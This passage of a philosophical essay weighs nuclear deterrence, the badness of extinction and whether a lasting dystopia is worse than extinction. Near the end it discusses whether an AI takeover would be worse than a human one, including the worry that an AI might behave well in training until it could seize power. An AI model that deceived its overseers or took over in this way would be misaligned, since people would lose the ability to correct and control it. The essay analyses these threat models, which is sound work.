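| Either disaster | 9% | 8% |

In this case, nuclear war under deterrence is less likely than domination under disarmament, as Kavka thought. But disarmament still has the lower total chance of disaster, because domination under deterrence is more likely than war under disarmament, and by a larger margin. McMahan considers this plausible, since supporters of deterrence warned that small weaknesses in the American arsenal could let the Soviets force a surrender.

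Kavka's rule also leaves out how much worse one disaster is than the other. Suppose deterrence carries a 2% chance of war, disarmament carries a 10% chance of domination, and there are no other risks. The rule favours deterrence. If war is worth 0 and avoiding both disasters is worth 1, deterrence is worth 0.98. But someone who rated domination at 0.9, perhaps because they expected it to end within a few generations, would value disarmament at 0.99. Deterrence is the better choice only if domination is worth less than 0.8.

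McMahan proposes a different rule, under which a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely without making a much less bad one more likely by a significantly greater amount. His case for unilateral disarmament combines this rule with the value judgement that nuclear war is considerably worse than Soviet domination, especially for future generations, and the forecast that disarmament would reduce the chance of war by about as much as it raised the chance of domination. He concedes that the argument would be weaker if deterrence were already very safe, because disarmament could then reduce the risk of war only a little but could still greatly increase the risk of domination.

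### Lackey's calculation

Douglas Lackey, another American philosopher, thought that rough numbers were good enough to reject deterrence. He compared a war between two nuclear powers, the most likely kind under deterrence, with a one-sided Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985) restates his argument that the war between two powers would kill at least fifteen times as many people. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if it makes war more than fifteen times less likely, and Lackey did not believe that it did.

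If a disarmed United States had a 10% chance of suffering a nuclear attack, for example, deterrence would be better only if its chance of war were below about 0.67%. The fifteenfold ratio and the chances of war are forecasts, but counting mainly lives is a value judgement, and it leaves out the loss of freedom under Soviet rule. If disarmament also brought a 20% chance of domination, and domination were as bad as three one-sided attacks, deterrence would be better at any risk of war below about 4.7%, seven times Lackey's limit.

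Counting future generations could move the limit in the other direction, because a war that caused extinction would be far more than fifteen times as bad as a one-sided attack. McMahan reports that most scientists thought even a large nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction, though he expected such a war to reduce both the number of future people and their quality of life.

Lackey and McMahan also doubted that disarmament would lead to lasting domination. They expected the Soviet Union to struggle to control a large, hostile country, and a West without nuclear weapons would still have conventional armies. Like Russell's forecast, theirs lowers the expected loss from disarmament but doesn't make tyranny itself any less bad.

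### What the Soviet collapse can settle

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, and the Cold War ended without a nuclear war. Russell was right that a Communist tyranny could end, and Hook was right that the West could avoid both disasters without disarming, so we cannot tell from the outcome whose values were better.

The Soviet collapse is also weak evidence about a tyranny that ruled the whole world. The Soviet government had powerful rivals throughout its roughly seventy years, and its citizens could compare their lives with those of people elsewhere. Hook warned of a government with a nuclear monopoly and no free countries left outside it. A world government might not be vulnerable to whatever brought down the Soviet system, especially if that government could rely on AI instead of human supporters.

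The absence of nuclear war does not show that deterrence was safe. From the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 to the Soviet Union's dissolution in 1991, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would have been about 96% at a constant risk of 0.1% a year, 66% at 1%, and 43% at 2%. Those 42 years without nuclear war therefore favour the lowest of these risks over the highest by a factor of only about two. The United States also never disarmed unilaterally, so nobody learned how likely Soviet domination would have been if it had.

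## Why human extinction is bad, and how bad

Russell and Hook agreed that human extinction would be terrible. Most people would too, but Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that there is less agreement about why. Why extinction is bad affects how it compares with a long future that falls far short of what was possible.

### Three harms

Extinction could do harm in three ways:

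- It could kill everyone alive, about eight billion people.
- It would prevent the existence of everyone who would otherwise have lived later.
- It would end the projects, traditions and values that need successors to continue them.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a case without the first harm. A pill gives everyone alive the best life they could have but makes them infertile. If everyone takes it, nobody dies early, and humanity ends with that generation. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) illustrates the case with numbers. People alive now have a wellbeing of 10 if they all take the pill and 8 if many refuse, and the later generations who exist because many refused have a wellbeing of 10. Anyone who thinks it would be worse for everyone to take the pill must be relying on the second or third harm, since the people alive are better off with it.

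### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly the best outcome, and the war that kills everyone is the worst. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction.

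If only deaths count, the first difference is 99 times as large, because the 99% war kills about 7.9 billion people and extinction adds another 80 million. Parfit predicted that most people would think the first difference was greater, which psychologists have since tested in surveys. But he thought the second was "very much greater". His reason, in a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias, is that civilization so far may be only a tiny fraction of all civilized history. The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could live out the rest of that history.

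His ranking therefore depends on the survivors recovering. Suppose that peace would lead to $N$ billion future lives, that the survivors have a probability $r$ of recovering fully, and that otherwise they die out. If future lives count as much as present ones, the second difference is greater when

$$0.08 + rN > 7.92 + (1-r)N, \quad \text{or} \quad r > \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{3.92}{N}.$$

If the future is long, $N$ is so large that the last term is negligible, and Parfit is right only if recovery is more likely than not. If recovery is less likely than that, the 99% war already causes most of the damage.

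### The total view and astronomical waste

Parfit's ranking follows most easily from the total view, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more wellbeing in total, across everyone who ever lives. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how much wellbeing might be at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about $10^{13}$ stars. An advanced civilization might be able to use the energy of each star to run $10^{42}$ computer operations per second, and a human brain performs about $10^{17}$. One star could then support $10^{25}$ simulated minds, and the supercluster $10^{38}$. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means $10^{38}$ fewer lives, or about $10^{29}$ per second.

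Bostrom also gives a lower figure that leaves out simulated minds. Ten billion biological humans around each star would make $10^{23}$ people, and each second of delay would lose more than $10^{13}$ lives.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, although these numbers seem to be a reason to develop technology as fast as possible. If the stars stayed usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of the total, the same expected loss as a rise of one percentage point in the risk of never settling them at all. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a delay of ten years if it lowers that risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

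The total view, which ranks futures by their sum of wellbeing, can also favour futures that few people would want. In the abstract of a *Philosophical Quarterly* paper, Owen Clifton objects that this view cannot explain why losing a utopia would matter terribly but losing a dystopia would not. A dystopia may contain more total wellbeing than a utopia. For example, a utopia of ten billion people on Earth that lasted a billion years would contain $10^{17}$ lives of a century each. A regime that ruled $10^{23}$ people, each with a hundred-thousandth as much wellbeing as a person in the utopia, would produce ten times the utopia's total in a single century.

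### If people who never exist don't count

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody who exists or will exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this as being in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people. On these views, extinction is bad mainly because it harms people now alive. Bostrom estimated that a sudden extinction would cut an average of 40 years from the lives of the six billion people alive when he wrote. At the same average, eight billion people would lose 320 billion years of life. Bostrom thought the loss was comparable to the losses from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but would not always take priority.

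Bostrom added that some people now alive might live long enough to benefit from settling space, for instance if a technological "singularity" came in their lifetimes or ageing became reversible. They might then enjoy billions of years of subjective experience. Even a 1% chance of this could outweigh everything else at stake for them, which gives person-affecting utilitarians a reason to hurry. About 60 million people die each year, so during a ten-year delay roughly 600 million people, or 7.5% of those now alive, would die before getting this chance. On this view, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 7.5 percentage points, millions of times more than a total utilitarian would require.

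Person-affecting views usually come with an asymmetry, which McMahan named and later criticized. Most people think it is wrong to create a child whose life would be miserable, but not wrong to decline to create a child whose life would be happy. According to Roberts, McMahan argues that the two cases are on a par, because both children matter for their own sakes and existence makes a great difference to both. If the first child's misery is a reason against creating it, the second child's happiness should be a reason in favour. Roberts also reports that McMahan now considers extinction the worst of all practically possible outcomes.

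Roberts replies that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The miserable child's suffering therefore counts, but the happy child's loss does not, because the child misses out only if it never exists. On this view, parents can have a duty to treat their children well without having a duty to create them. McMahan has to show that this distinction is mistaken before he can conclude that extinction is bad because of the people it prevents from existing.

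Neutrality about creating people also needs a limit, as the philosopher John Broome showed. If creating a child with a wellbeing of 5 is exactly as good as not creating it, and so is creating the same child with a wellbeing of 10, then creating the child with 5 must be as good as creating it with 10. Roberts avoids this by treating the creation of a person as neutral only if no available alternative is better for that person.

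The asymmetry has an awkward consequence, because any long future will almost certainly include some miserable people. If their lives count against the future and happy lives count for nothing, painless extinction would be better than almost any future, however good. Defenders of the asymmetry can reply that happy lives may make up for miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create happy lives. Some suffering-focused views, which give priority to preventing suffering, come closer to accepting that extinction would be better.

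Contractualism leads to a similar result for different reasons. For a contractualist, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the objections must come from individuals. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from existing, end rational life and civilization, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. Finneron-Burns argues that contractualists can accept only the last two. A nuclear war would still gravely wrong everyone it killed. But if everyone freely took Glover's pill, and nobody was distressed about it, contractualists would have little objection.

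Beard and Kaczmarek's *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019) disputes the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. Contractualists may also have to consider the claims of the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard's *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* argues that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would wrong earlier generations who gave up life, limb or livelihood for the sake of posterity. Those sacrifices would be worthwhile only if later generations existed and lived worthwhile lives.

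### Valuing humanity's survival for its own sake

The third harm does not depend on adding up welfare. *The Afterlife* (Scheffler 2012) asks how someone would react to learning that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after their death at a normal age. Few people would be indifferent, and few would weigh the joy the asteroid prevents against the suffering before deciding whether to mind. Scheffler expects people to be dismayed and to lose interest in many of their projects.

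Cancer research, for example, would be vulnerable because a cure may take generations to find, and even an immediate cure would help people for only a short time. Much political activism, building and scientific work has the same weakness. Many people would also no longer want children.

Part of the dismay comes from the sudden deaths of friends and family. To exclude those deaths from the scenario, Scheffler uses the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people stop having babies. People in the novel lose interest even in immediate pleasures such as food, sex, art and nature, according to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare.

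One possible explanation is that it makes no sense to pursue a goal nobody can reach. Scheffler answers that people are happy to work towards goals they expect others to reach after they die. The end of humanity would undermine that work in a way their own deaths do not. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the survival of others matters more to us than our own survival.

This is a conjecture, as Scheffler admits, because nobody has faced the situation and a novel is not evidence of how people would behave. A last generation might still find enough meaning in friendship, music and looking after one another. In *A good exit*, Handfield thinks the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour prolonging it for a time, but Handfield expects that they will eventually favour ending it.

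Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. People who recognize the value of a great work of art or a culture want to preserve it, and Frick thinks the right response to humanity's value is likewise to sustain it. This gives us a reason to ensure that humanity survives in a flourishing state, though that reason could lapse if future lives were going to be very bad. Clifton considers the related view that the continuation of rational activity is valuable, but objects that "we have reason to make people rational, not to make rational people."

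In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo (2024) argues that views like Frick's and Scheffler's face a problem when survival and welfare conflict. Extinction seems better than an endless future of miserable lives, but worse than an endless future of lives barely worth living. Fanciullo then imagines futures that mix lives just above and just below the point at which life is worth living.

Suppose there will be a million future people, each barely good life adds 1 unit of value, each barely bad life subtracts 1, and humanity's survival adds 100. Survival is then better than extinction until the bad lives outnumber the good by 100, so Frick would have to prefer some futures with more bad lives than good ones. Fanciullo finds this implausible and thinks any rule to prevent it would be arbitrary. Someone who values humanity for its own sake might accept slightly more bad lives than good ones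 if humanity survives. They could also say that humanity has this value only when its members live well enough. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds that such conditional views have advantages over those that value humanity unconditionally, but face a challenge of their own.

### Extinction and a lasting but mediocre future

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) describes a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major technological progress. To compare this plateau with extinction, suppose ten billion people are alive at any time, each lives for a century, and their lives are worth living. The top of the 0-to-1 scale is a supercluster of $10^{23}$ equally happy people that also lasts a billion years.

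| View | What extinction loses, compared with the plateau | Value weight of the plateau |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | About $10^{17}$ lives | About $10^{-13}$ |
| Person-affecting view | The remaining years of people now alive | Near 1, if they do as well on the plateau as in the best future |
| Frick | Humanity itself | High, if people on the plateau flourish and humanity's value does not grow in proportion to its size |
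| Scheffler | The successors that present projects need | High, if those projects and traditions continue |

On the total view, extinction is enormously worse than the plateau, which would contain nearly a million times as many people as have ever lived. But the settled supercluster would contain $10^{30}$ lives, so on a scale from extinction to settling the supercluster, the plateau is barely above extinction. A total utilitarian should give up a guaranteed plateau for a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the supercluster, even if failure meant extinction. That gamble would produce $10^{18}$ lives on average, ten times as many as the plateau.

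The other three views can make extinction much less bad in absolute terms, but they put a much larger share of the scale between extinction and the plateau. The choice between concentration and diffusion depends on relative values, so the second effect matters more to it. For example, a single authority might be able to guarantee the plateau by restricting AI, while wide access would bring a 90% chance of settling the supercluster and a 10% chance of extinction. The total utilitarian should then choose wide access, but someone who values the plateau at 0.95 should choose the authority.

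Contractualists judge actions by the complaints people could make about them, so contractualism does not supply a weight. People alive today could object both to a 10% risk of death and to rules limiting what they can do with AI. A contractualist would have to decide which objection is stronger.

### If AI successors flourish

Greaves argued that extinction might be less bad if AI systems with good lives took humanity's place. Whether this would count as extinction depends partly on what "humanity" means, and Finneron-Burns (2024) points out in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word in many ways. On a broad definition like Ord's, a peaceful handover to AI might not be extinction.

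On the total view, a happy AI is as good as an equally happy human. Bostrom's larger estimate counts simulated minds, so most of the value could remain if AIs replaced humans. That depends on whether the AIs are conscious and whether their lives go well. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they have excellent lives and the future is worth 1, a 30% chance that they feel nothing and it is worth 0, and a 10% chance that they suffer and it is worth −1. The future after human extinction is then worth 0.5 on average, not counting the deaths of those alive.

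In the invented forecasts used earlier, the risk of extinction was 5% under concentration and 10% under diffusion. Raising the value of extinction from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.025 to the expected value of concentration and 0.05 to that of diffusion. With disorder at 0.8, the break-even weight for dystopia rises from 0.4 to about 0.57, which makes concentration harder to justify. The change would be smaller if some of the extinction risk came from engineered pandemics, which might leave no AI civilization behind.

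Happy AI successors would not compensate the people whom an AI killed, so a person-affecting or contractualist objection to the killing would remain. Frick's reason to sustain humanity would also remain if "humanity" means human beings, just as a fine new painting does not make up for the loss of one that has burned. Scheffler's reasons might remain only in part. AI successors might continue mathematics and remember human history but have no use for a religion or a family business.

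### Does "potential" build in one set of values?

Cremer and Kemp object that defining existential risk by lost potential ties the whole field to one group's values. They trace the usual definitions to a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism, transhumanism (the belief that it would be valuable for humans to become something beyond human), and strong longtermism (the belief that effects on the far future should sometimes decide what we do now). Bostrom's original definition counts both nuclear extinction and their billion-year plateau as existential catastrophes, and Cremer and Kemp think most people would be surprised to see the two in the same category.

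Cremer and Kemp also offer evidence that these beliefs are unusual. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying the causes and likelihood of extinction separately from whether it is morally bad, and giving the public more say in which risks to take.

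As Cremer and Kemp acknowledge, these surveys show that the beliefs are unrepresentative, not that they are false. Bostrom also argues that the case for avoiding existential risk does not require utilitarianism. It holds for people who value relationships, character or beauty, as long as a significant part of what they value adds up across lives and they do not heavily discount the future. This argument does not cover person-affecting views, and probably does not cover Frick's.

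Greaves's definition, based on lost expected value, is a better reply because it leaves open what is valuable. Someone who values the plateau at $10^{-13}$ would count it as an existential catastrophe, while someone who values it at 0.95 would not. Cremer and Kemp worry that abstract definitions like this hide the assumptions people put into them, which is a good reason for researchers to state their weights.

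Separating the study of extinction from its ethics would help with estimating probabilities, since people can estimate the chance of a deadly pandemic without agreeing on how bad extinction is. But a government choosing between concentration and diffusion would still need to judge how bad each outcome is, and the public could help make that judgment, as Cremer and Kemp want.

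## What makes a permanent dystopia bad, and whether it is worse than extinction

If extinction is bad because it prevents good lives, it matters whether the lives it prevents would have been good. A permanent dystopia might contain so much misery that an empty future would be better. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a truly perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. "As bad" follows from Ord's idea of lost potential, since both outcomes rule out a good future. "Worse" needs a separate argument with three premises:

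- Lives in the dystopia are bad on balance, meaning that misery outweighs happiness across the whole population.
- Very many people live in it.
- It never ends.

On the total view, a dystopia is worse than an empty world if its misery outweighs its happiness, even if some people live well. If a privileged 10% have a wellbeing of 5 and everyone else has −1, the average is −0.4, so an empty world would be better. If everyone else had −0.5 instead, the average would be 0.05, and the dystopia would be slightly better than an empty world.

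The number of people a dystopia rules and how long it lasts matter because extinction also does harm. Extinction would take 320 billion years of life from people now alive. Suppose each of those years counts as a full loss, however unhappy it would have been. A regime that ruled eight billion people, and made the average year a tenth as bad as an ordinary year is good, would need 400 years to do as much harm. If the regime then fell and a long, happy future followed, survival would still have been better than extinction.

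Even a dystopia that met all three conditions might be only slightly worse than extinction. A regime could rule Cremer and Kemp's billion-year plateau and make its people suffer as intensely as the inhabitants of a settled supercluster would flourish. On the total view, its value weight would be about $-10^{-13}$, as far below zero as the happy plateau was above it. A total utilitarian who hopes for space settlement should therefore treat an Earthbound dystopia and extinction as almost equally bad. Someone who thinks of a flourishing future as a happy Earth of the same size and duration would instead give the regime a weight of −1.

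### Three test cases

| Case | What life is like | Are lives bad on balance? | Who wants it to end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terror state | Informers, prison camps, hunger and arbitrary punishment | Probably | Almost everyone except the rulers |
| Prosperous autocracy | Wealth, safety and private choice, but no say in who governs | Probably not | Some people, perhaps many |
| Contented population | Constant pleasure, with trivial or false values | Not by its members' own account | Almost nobody |

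The terror state fits the argument best. The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008) that brutal twentieth-century governments, such as those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians. He argues that only a small fraction of this brutality was needed to keep them in power, and that its main function was to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. A ruler with the same ambition might stay cruel after every rival was gone, although one with AI servants might not care what the population thought.

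How good the contented population's lives are depends on which theory of wellbeing is right. Hedonists, who think that only pleasure and pain matter, would call these lives excellent. Objective-list theorists would rate them much lower, because they think that knowledge, friendship and achievement are also good for people, whether or not people want them. But it is hard to see a pleasant, shallow life as worse than no life.

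A single regime may struggle to be miserable, populous and permanent at once. A terror state gives almost everyone a reason to rebel that a contented population lacks. Cruel rulers may also not want many subjects, since AI could replace the soldiers and workers they used to need. The argument that permanent dystopia is worse than extinction is strongest for a regime that AI protects from revolt and whose ruler wants a large number of victims, or doesn't mind creating them.

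### How people under harsh regimes rate their lives

Surveys offer some evidence about whether lives under harsh regimes are bad on balance. In the Gallup World Poll, people rate their lives from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best possible. Afghanistan came last of 147 countries in the World Happiness Report 2026 with an average of 1.45, according to KabulNow's *Afghanistan Again Ranked World’s Least Happy Country in 2026 Global Happiness Report* (2026). A year after the Taliban returned to power, Gallup's *Afghans Lose Hope Under the Taliban* (2022) classed 98% of Afghans as suffering. About a quarter called their current life the worst possible, and 39% expected it to be the worst possible in five years.

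The ladder does not mark the point at which life stops being worth living. If that point is at 1, the average Afghan life is slightly good, but if it is at 5, that life is very bad, and so are many lives in countries that are not dystopian. University of Toronto's *After 20-year war, Afghanistan reports lowest well-being in recorded history* acknowledges that people in different places may also understand the question differently. War, poverty and the loss of foreign aid lowered Afghan scores too, so the scores do not isolate the effect of tyranny.

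Outside researchers cannot freely survey North Koreans at home, so they ask people who have left. *Perceived Trajectories of Past, Present, and Future Life Satisfaction* (Lee, Kim et al., 2020) compared 300 defectors living in South Korea with 5,089 members of the general population. The defectors rated their lives five years earlier at 3.46 and their present lives at 5.30, while the South Koreans rated theirs at 6.18 and 5.91. Some defectors may already have left North Korea five years earlier, and people who escape are probably unhappier with the regime than those who stay. The samples also leave out everyone who died in North Korea's prison camps, so the results could make life under the regime look either worse or better than it is.

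Freedom seems to matter a great deal to North Koreans who reach the South. In a survey of some 2,500 refugees published in December 2025, 81.2% were satisfied with life there, and the main reasons included "being able to live freely" (Korea Economic Institute, *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea*). But satisfaction can also come from how people cope. *Associations between defense mechanisms and life satisfaction among North Korean refugees* (2021) found that, among 178 refugees, denial predicted overall satisfaction more strongly than any other defence mechanism measured. If denial has the same effect under a dictatorship, people there might report better lives than they have.

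The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is closer to the prosperous autocracy. It scored 6.821 in the 2026 happiness ranking and came 21st, ahead of the United States and the United Kingdom (Gajitos, *Why the UAE is still the happiest country in Arab world*, 2026). It came fourth in the world for freedom to make life choices (Madhyamam, *UAE ranks 21st globally, first in Arab world in 2026 Happiness Report*, 2026). This is good evidence that people can live well without choosing their government, but weaker evidence about a world regime, because most of the country's residents are foreigners who chose to move there and can leave.

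Fear may also distort the answers. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, warn that people in closed political systems may hide their opinions in case the authorities find out. *The Autocratic Trust Bias* used data on more than 80,000 people in 36 African countries and found that answers to sensitive questions changed substantially when respondents believed the government had commissioned the survey. But *In Search of Self-Censorship* found that people in many authoritarian countries are no more likely than people in democracies to skip questions about their government. Questions about one's own life are probably safer to answer honestly than questions about the regime.

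Zhou (2023) lists three explanations for why authoritarian governments often get higher approval than democratic ones: people lie out of fear, the government has indoctrinated them, or it performs well. People who lie out of fear give dishonest answers, but indoctrinated people may sincerely report that they are satisfied, so we cannot use surveys to tell a good society from the one in the third test case, whose population is contented.

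### Harms that remain when people are comfortable

Some harms do not depend on how people feel. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends a republican view of freedom, on which people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never does. He calls this condition domination. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree, and so are the subjects of a generous autocrat, who keep their comforts only as long as the autocrat allows. The Emirati score for freedom to make life choices does not measure domination, because people can feel free to choose a career or a home under a ruler who could take either away.

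Autonomy, the ability to direct one's life by values one has examined and could reject, is different from freedom from domination. The subjects of an easygoing monarch may have plenty of autonomy, although the monarch dominates them. If a regime shaped people's desires from birth, they might never want anything it forbade, but they would have little autonomy. They could lack autonomy even if their rulers had died out long ago and left only the system that shapes their values.

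A permanent regime could also end moral progress. If a world government had locked in the values of 1700, slavery might still be legal, and many of its supporters would have been sincere. Today's values probably contain mistakes we cannot see. In a discussion of *How to make the future better*, one participant thought it unlikely that a dictator would reach good moral views and act on them, and noted that the dictator would have nobody left to trade with. Another replied that a wise ruler could use AI to build new ways of making moral progress, although competition and decentralized power seem to have worked better in the past.

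A comfortable dystopia could waste most of humanity's potential, but extinction would also waste it and would end moral progress. These losses can bring a dystopia's value down towards zero, but not below it unless the locked-in values cause active harm, for example by allowing cruelty to animals on a huge scale. Domination and manipulation, however, wrong people who exist, so they could in principle give even a comfortable dystopia negative value.

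Having rulers who cannot be removed seems unlikely, by itself, to make a future worse than extinction. Most people in history lived under such rulers, and few of us would say it would have been better if none of them had been born. Someone who thinks a comfortable dystopia is worse than extinction must explain how it differs from those past societies. Permanence is one possible answer, since a medieval peasant's descendants could become free. But the loss of that hope would have to outweigh everything good in the lives of the people who lost it.

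### The case that survival is nearly always better

Russell thought that a bad world that might recover was better than an empty one. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), the libertarian philosopher Michael Huemer gives another reason to accept less freedom, arguing that the number of valuable future lives at stake could justify a fairly intrusive state. He explicitly excludes concentration camps and bans on criticizing the government, so his argument covers only states milder than the three test cases. It supports trading liberty for survival but does not show that life in a terror state is better than no life at all.

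Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, argues for survival even under a ruler most people would consider evil. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what someone would want if they knew every relevant fact and had time to become wiser. Habryka thinks that dictators are cruel mostly because they need to crush rivals and reward cronies, and that once secure, nearly all of them would want a world of flourishing people. They might torture their enemies forever, but a few thousand victims would be a tiny part of a civilization spread across space. The bad would outweigh the good only if a ruler created vast numbers of new people to torture. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* similarly argues that absolute, secure power would make most rulers kinder.

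Caplan's history, however, suggests that a ruler who no longer had to worry about losing power might still be brutal, if only a small fraction of totalitarian brutality was necessary to keep power. One commenter on Habryka's essay rated a future in which Putin controls advanced AI as worse than extinction, because some people enjoy terrorizing others for its own sake. A selfish ruler might also leave most of the universe empty and keep only a small court, and cruelty within the court would then be a large share of everything that happened. Habryka answered that most people want children and grandchildren, so the universe would eventually fill with people.

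Nobody knows how many people would stay cruel if they had nothing to fear. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026) very roughly estimates 5% to 50%. A commenter guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, and that perhaps 10% of those who reach great power do. If 10% of possible rulers would create a terrible world and the rest a good one, survival is better than extinction on average unless the terrible world is more than nine times as bad as the good one is good. At 50%, survival is worse on average if the terrible world is even slightly more bad than the good one is good, which is easier to believe on moral views that give extra weight to suffering.

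### Rule by a human or by an AI

People who would accept a human dictator to avoid losing control of AI assume that a human would rule better. Tom Davidson questions this assumption in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He compares a future in which a person or small group uses AI to take over the world with one in which an AI takes over for itself.

Davidson expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, and everyday life still often rewards them. AI developers can choose what behaviour to reward, and can monitor an AI's actions and even its thinking far more closely than anyone can monitor a person's.

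But few people would try to seize the world, so the comparison should be between the people who would and the AIs that would. We know roughly how much human values vary, but an AI's values could be very strange. So even if AIs had better values on average, the ones that seized power could have worse values than the humans who would. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we score values so that higher is better, and the scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for humans, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those who score below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6.

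Davidson then argues that a cut-off like this is misleading, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect law, freedom and cooperation, and only partly on their long-term goals. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human control and correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good goals.

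People willing to take over the world are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Some would be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. A very capable AI would also make fewer disastrous mistakes, although a human who followed AI advice could do equally well. Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but warns that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity instead of kindness, and might then waste large parts of the future.

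Readers of the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed several steps in its argument. One thought it was right if alignment is easy and wrong if alignment is hard. Another said that good behaviour in training reveals little about an AI's goals, since a smart enough AI with almost any goal would behave well until it could take over. If so, Davidson has no good evidence that AIs have better values than people to begin with.

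Other readers thought an AI was far more likely than a human to cause extinction, because almost nobody wants humanity to end, and even tyrants want other people to love or fear them. A sceptic replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, and that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if AIs could have replaced the people he relied on. The first readers answered that any survivors would still have a chance of a better world.

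Several readers also thought a human dictatorship would be easier to recover from, because a human ruler can die or have a change of heart. But AI could remove much of this advantage by helping a ruler become immortal and avoid assassination.

The comparison matters most when making one kind of takeover less likely makes the other more likely. Suppose concentrating AI power lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 20% to 10%, raises the chance that a person seizes the world from 5% to 15%, and changes nothing else. If a world ruled by a human usurper has a weight of 0.3 and one ruled by an AI has a weight of 0, concentration raises expected value by 0.03. For someone who agrees with Davidson and swaps those weights, it lowers expected value by 0.03.

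## Whether a dystopia could last forever

Russell expected a world tyranny to pass, while Hook feared that it would not. The value weight of a dystopia depends heavily on who is right, because a regime that falls leaves time for a better future. Suppose a regime has the same chance $h$ of collapsing every year. Its chance of surviving $t$ years is $(1-h)^t$, and its expected length in years is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} t\,h\,(1-h)^{t-1} = \frac{1}{h}.$$

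A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year lasts a century on average, and one with a one-in-a-million chance lasts a million years.

The next table applies this to a billion-year future, assuming that a year under the regime is as bad as a flourishing year is good, and that a full recovery follows the collapse.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Average length | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Average share of the billion years | Value weight |
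|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 0.004% | 0.00001% | 0.9999998 |
| One in a million | 1 million years | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.998 |
| One in a billion | 1 billion years | Almost 100% | 63% | −0.26 |
| One in a trillion | 1 trillion years | Almost 100% | 99.95% | −0.999 |

Even a million-year dystopia would take up about a thousandth of this future. On the total view, if recovery is certain after a collapse, the dystopia is worse than extinction only when its yearly chance of collapse is below about 1.6 in a billion.

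Nobody knows the right value of $h$, and the average duration depends mostly on the cases where the regime lasts longest. Someone who is 90% confident that $h$ is 1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in a million, should expect the regime to last about 100,000 years on average.

### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, record 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from. By this definition, Egypt's regime survived President Sadat's assassination because the next president came from his inner circle, but Iran's monarchy ended in 1979 when clerics replaced the Shah. Leaders lasted about seven years on average, and regimes about twice as long. Unbroken periods of autocracy, which can include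 several regimes, lasted roughly twice as long as regimes.

Monarchies had about a 2% chance of collapsing each year, and military regimes about 13%. If those rates stayed constant, a monarchy would last 50 years on average and a military regime about eight. But more than half of the collapses led to another autocracy. If every collapse had a 50% chance of producing an equally bad regime, tyranny would last twice as long on average as a single regime.

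Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost every part of life, have also been short-lived. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years and the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four. North Korea's Kim dynasty is an exception and had been in power for 76 years by 2024, but 80,000 Hours concludes that no oppressive regime has kept the same form for more than about a century.

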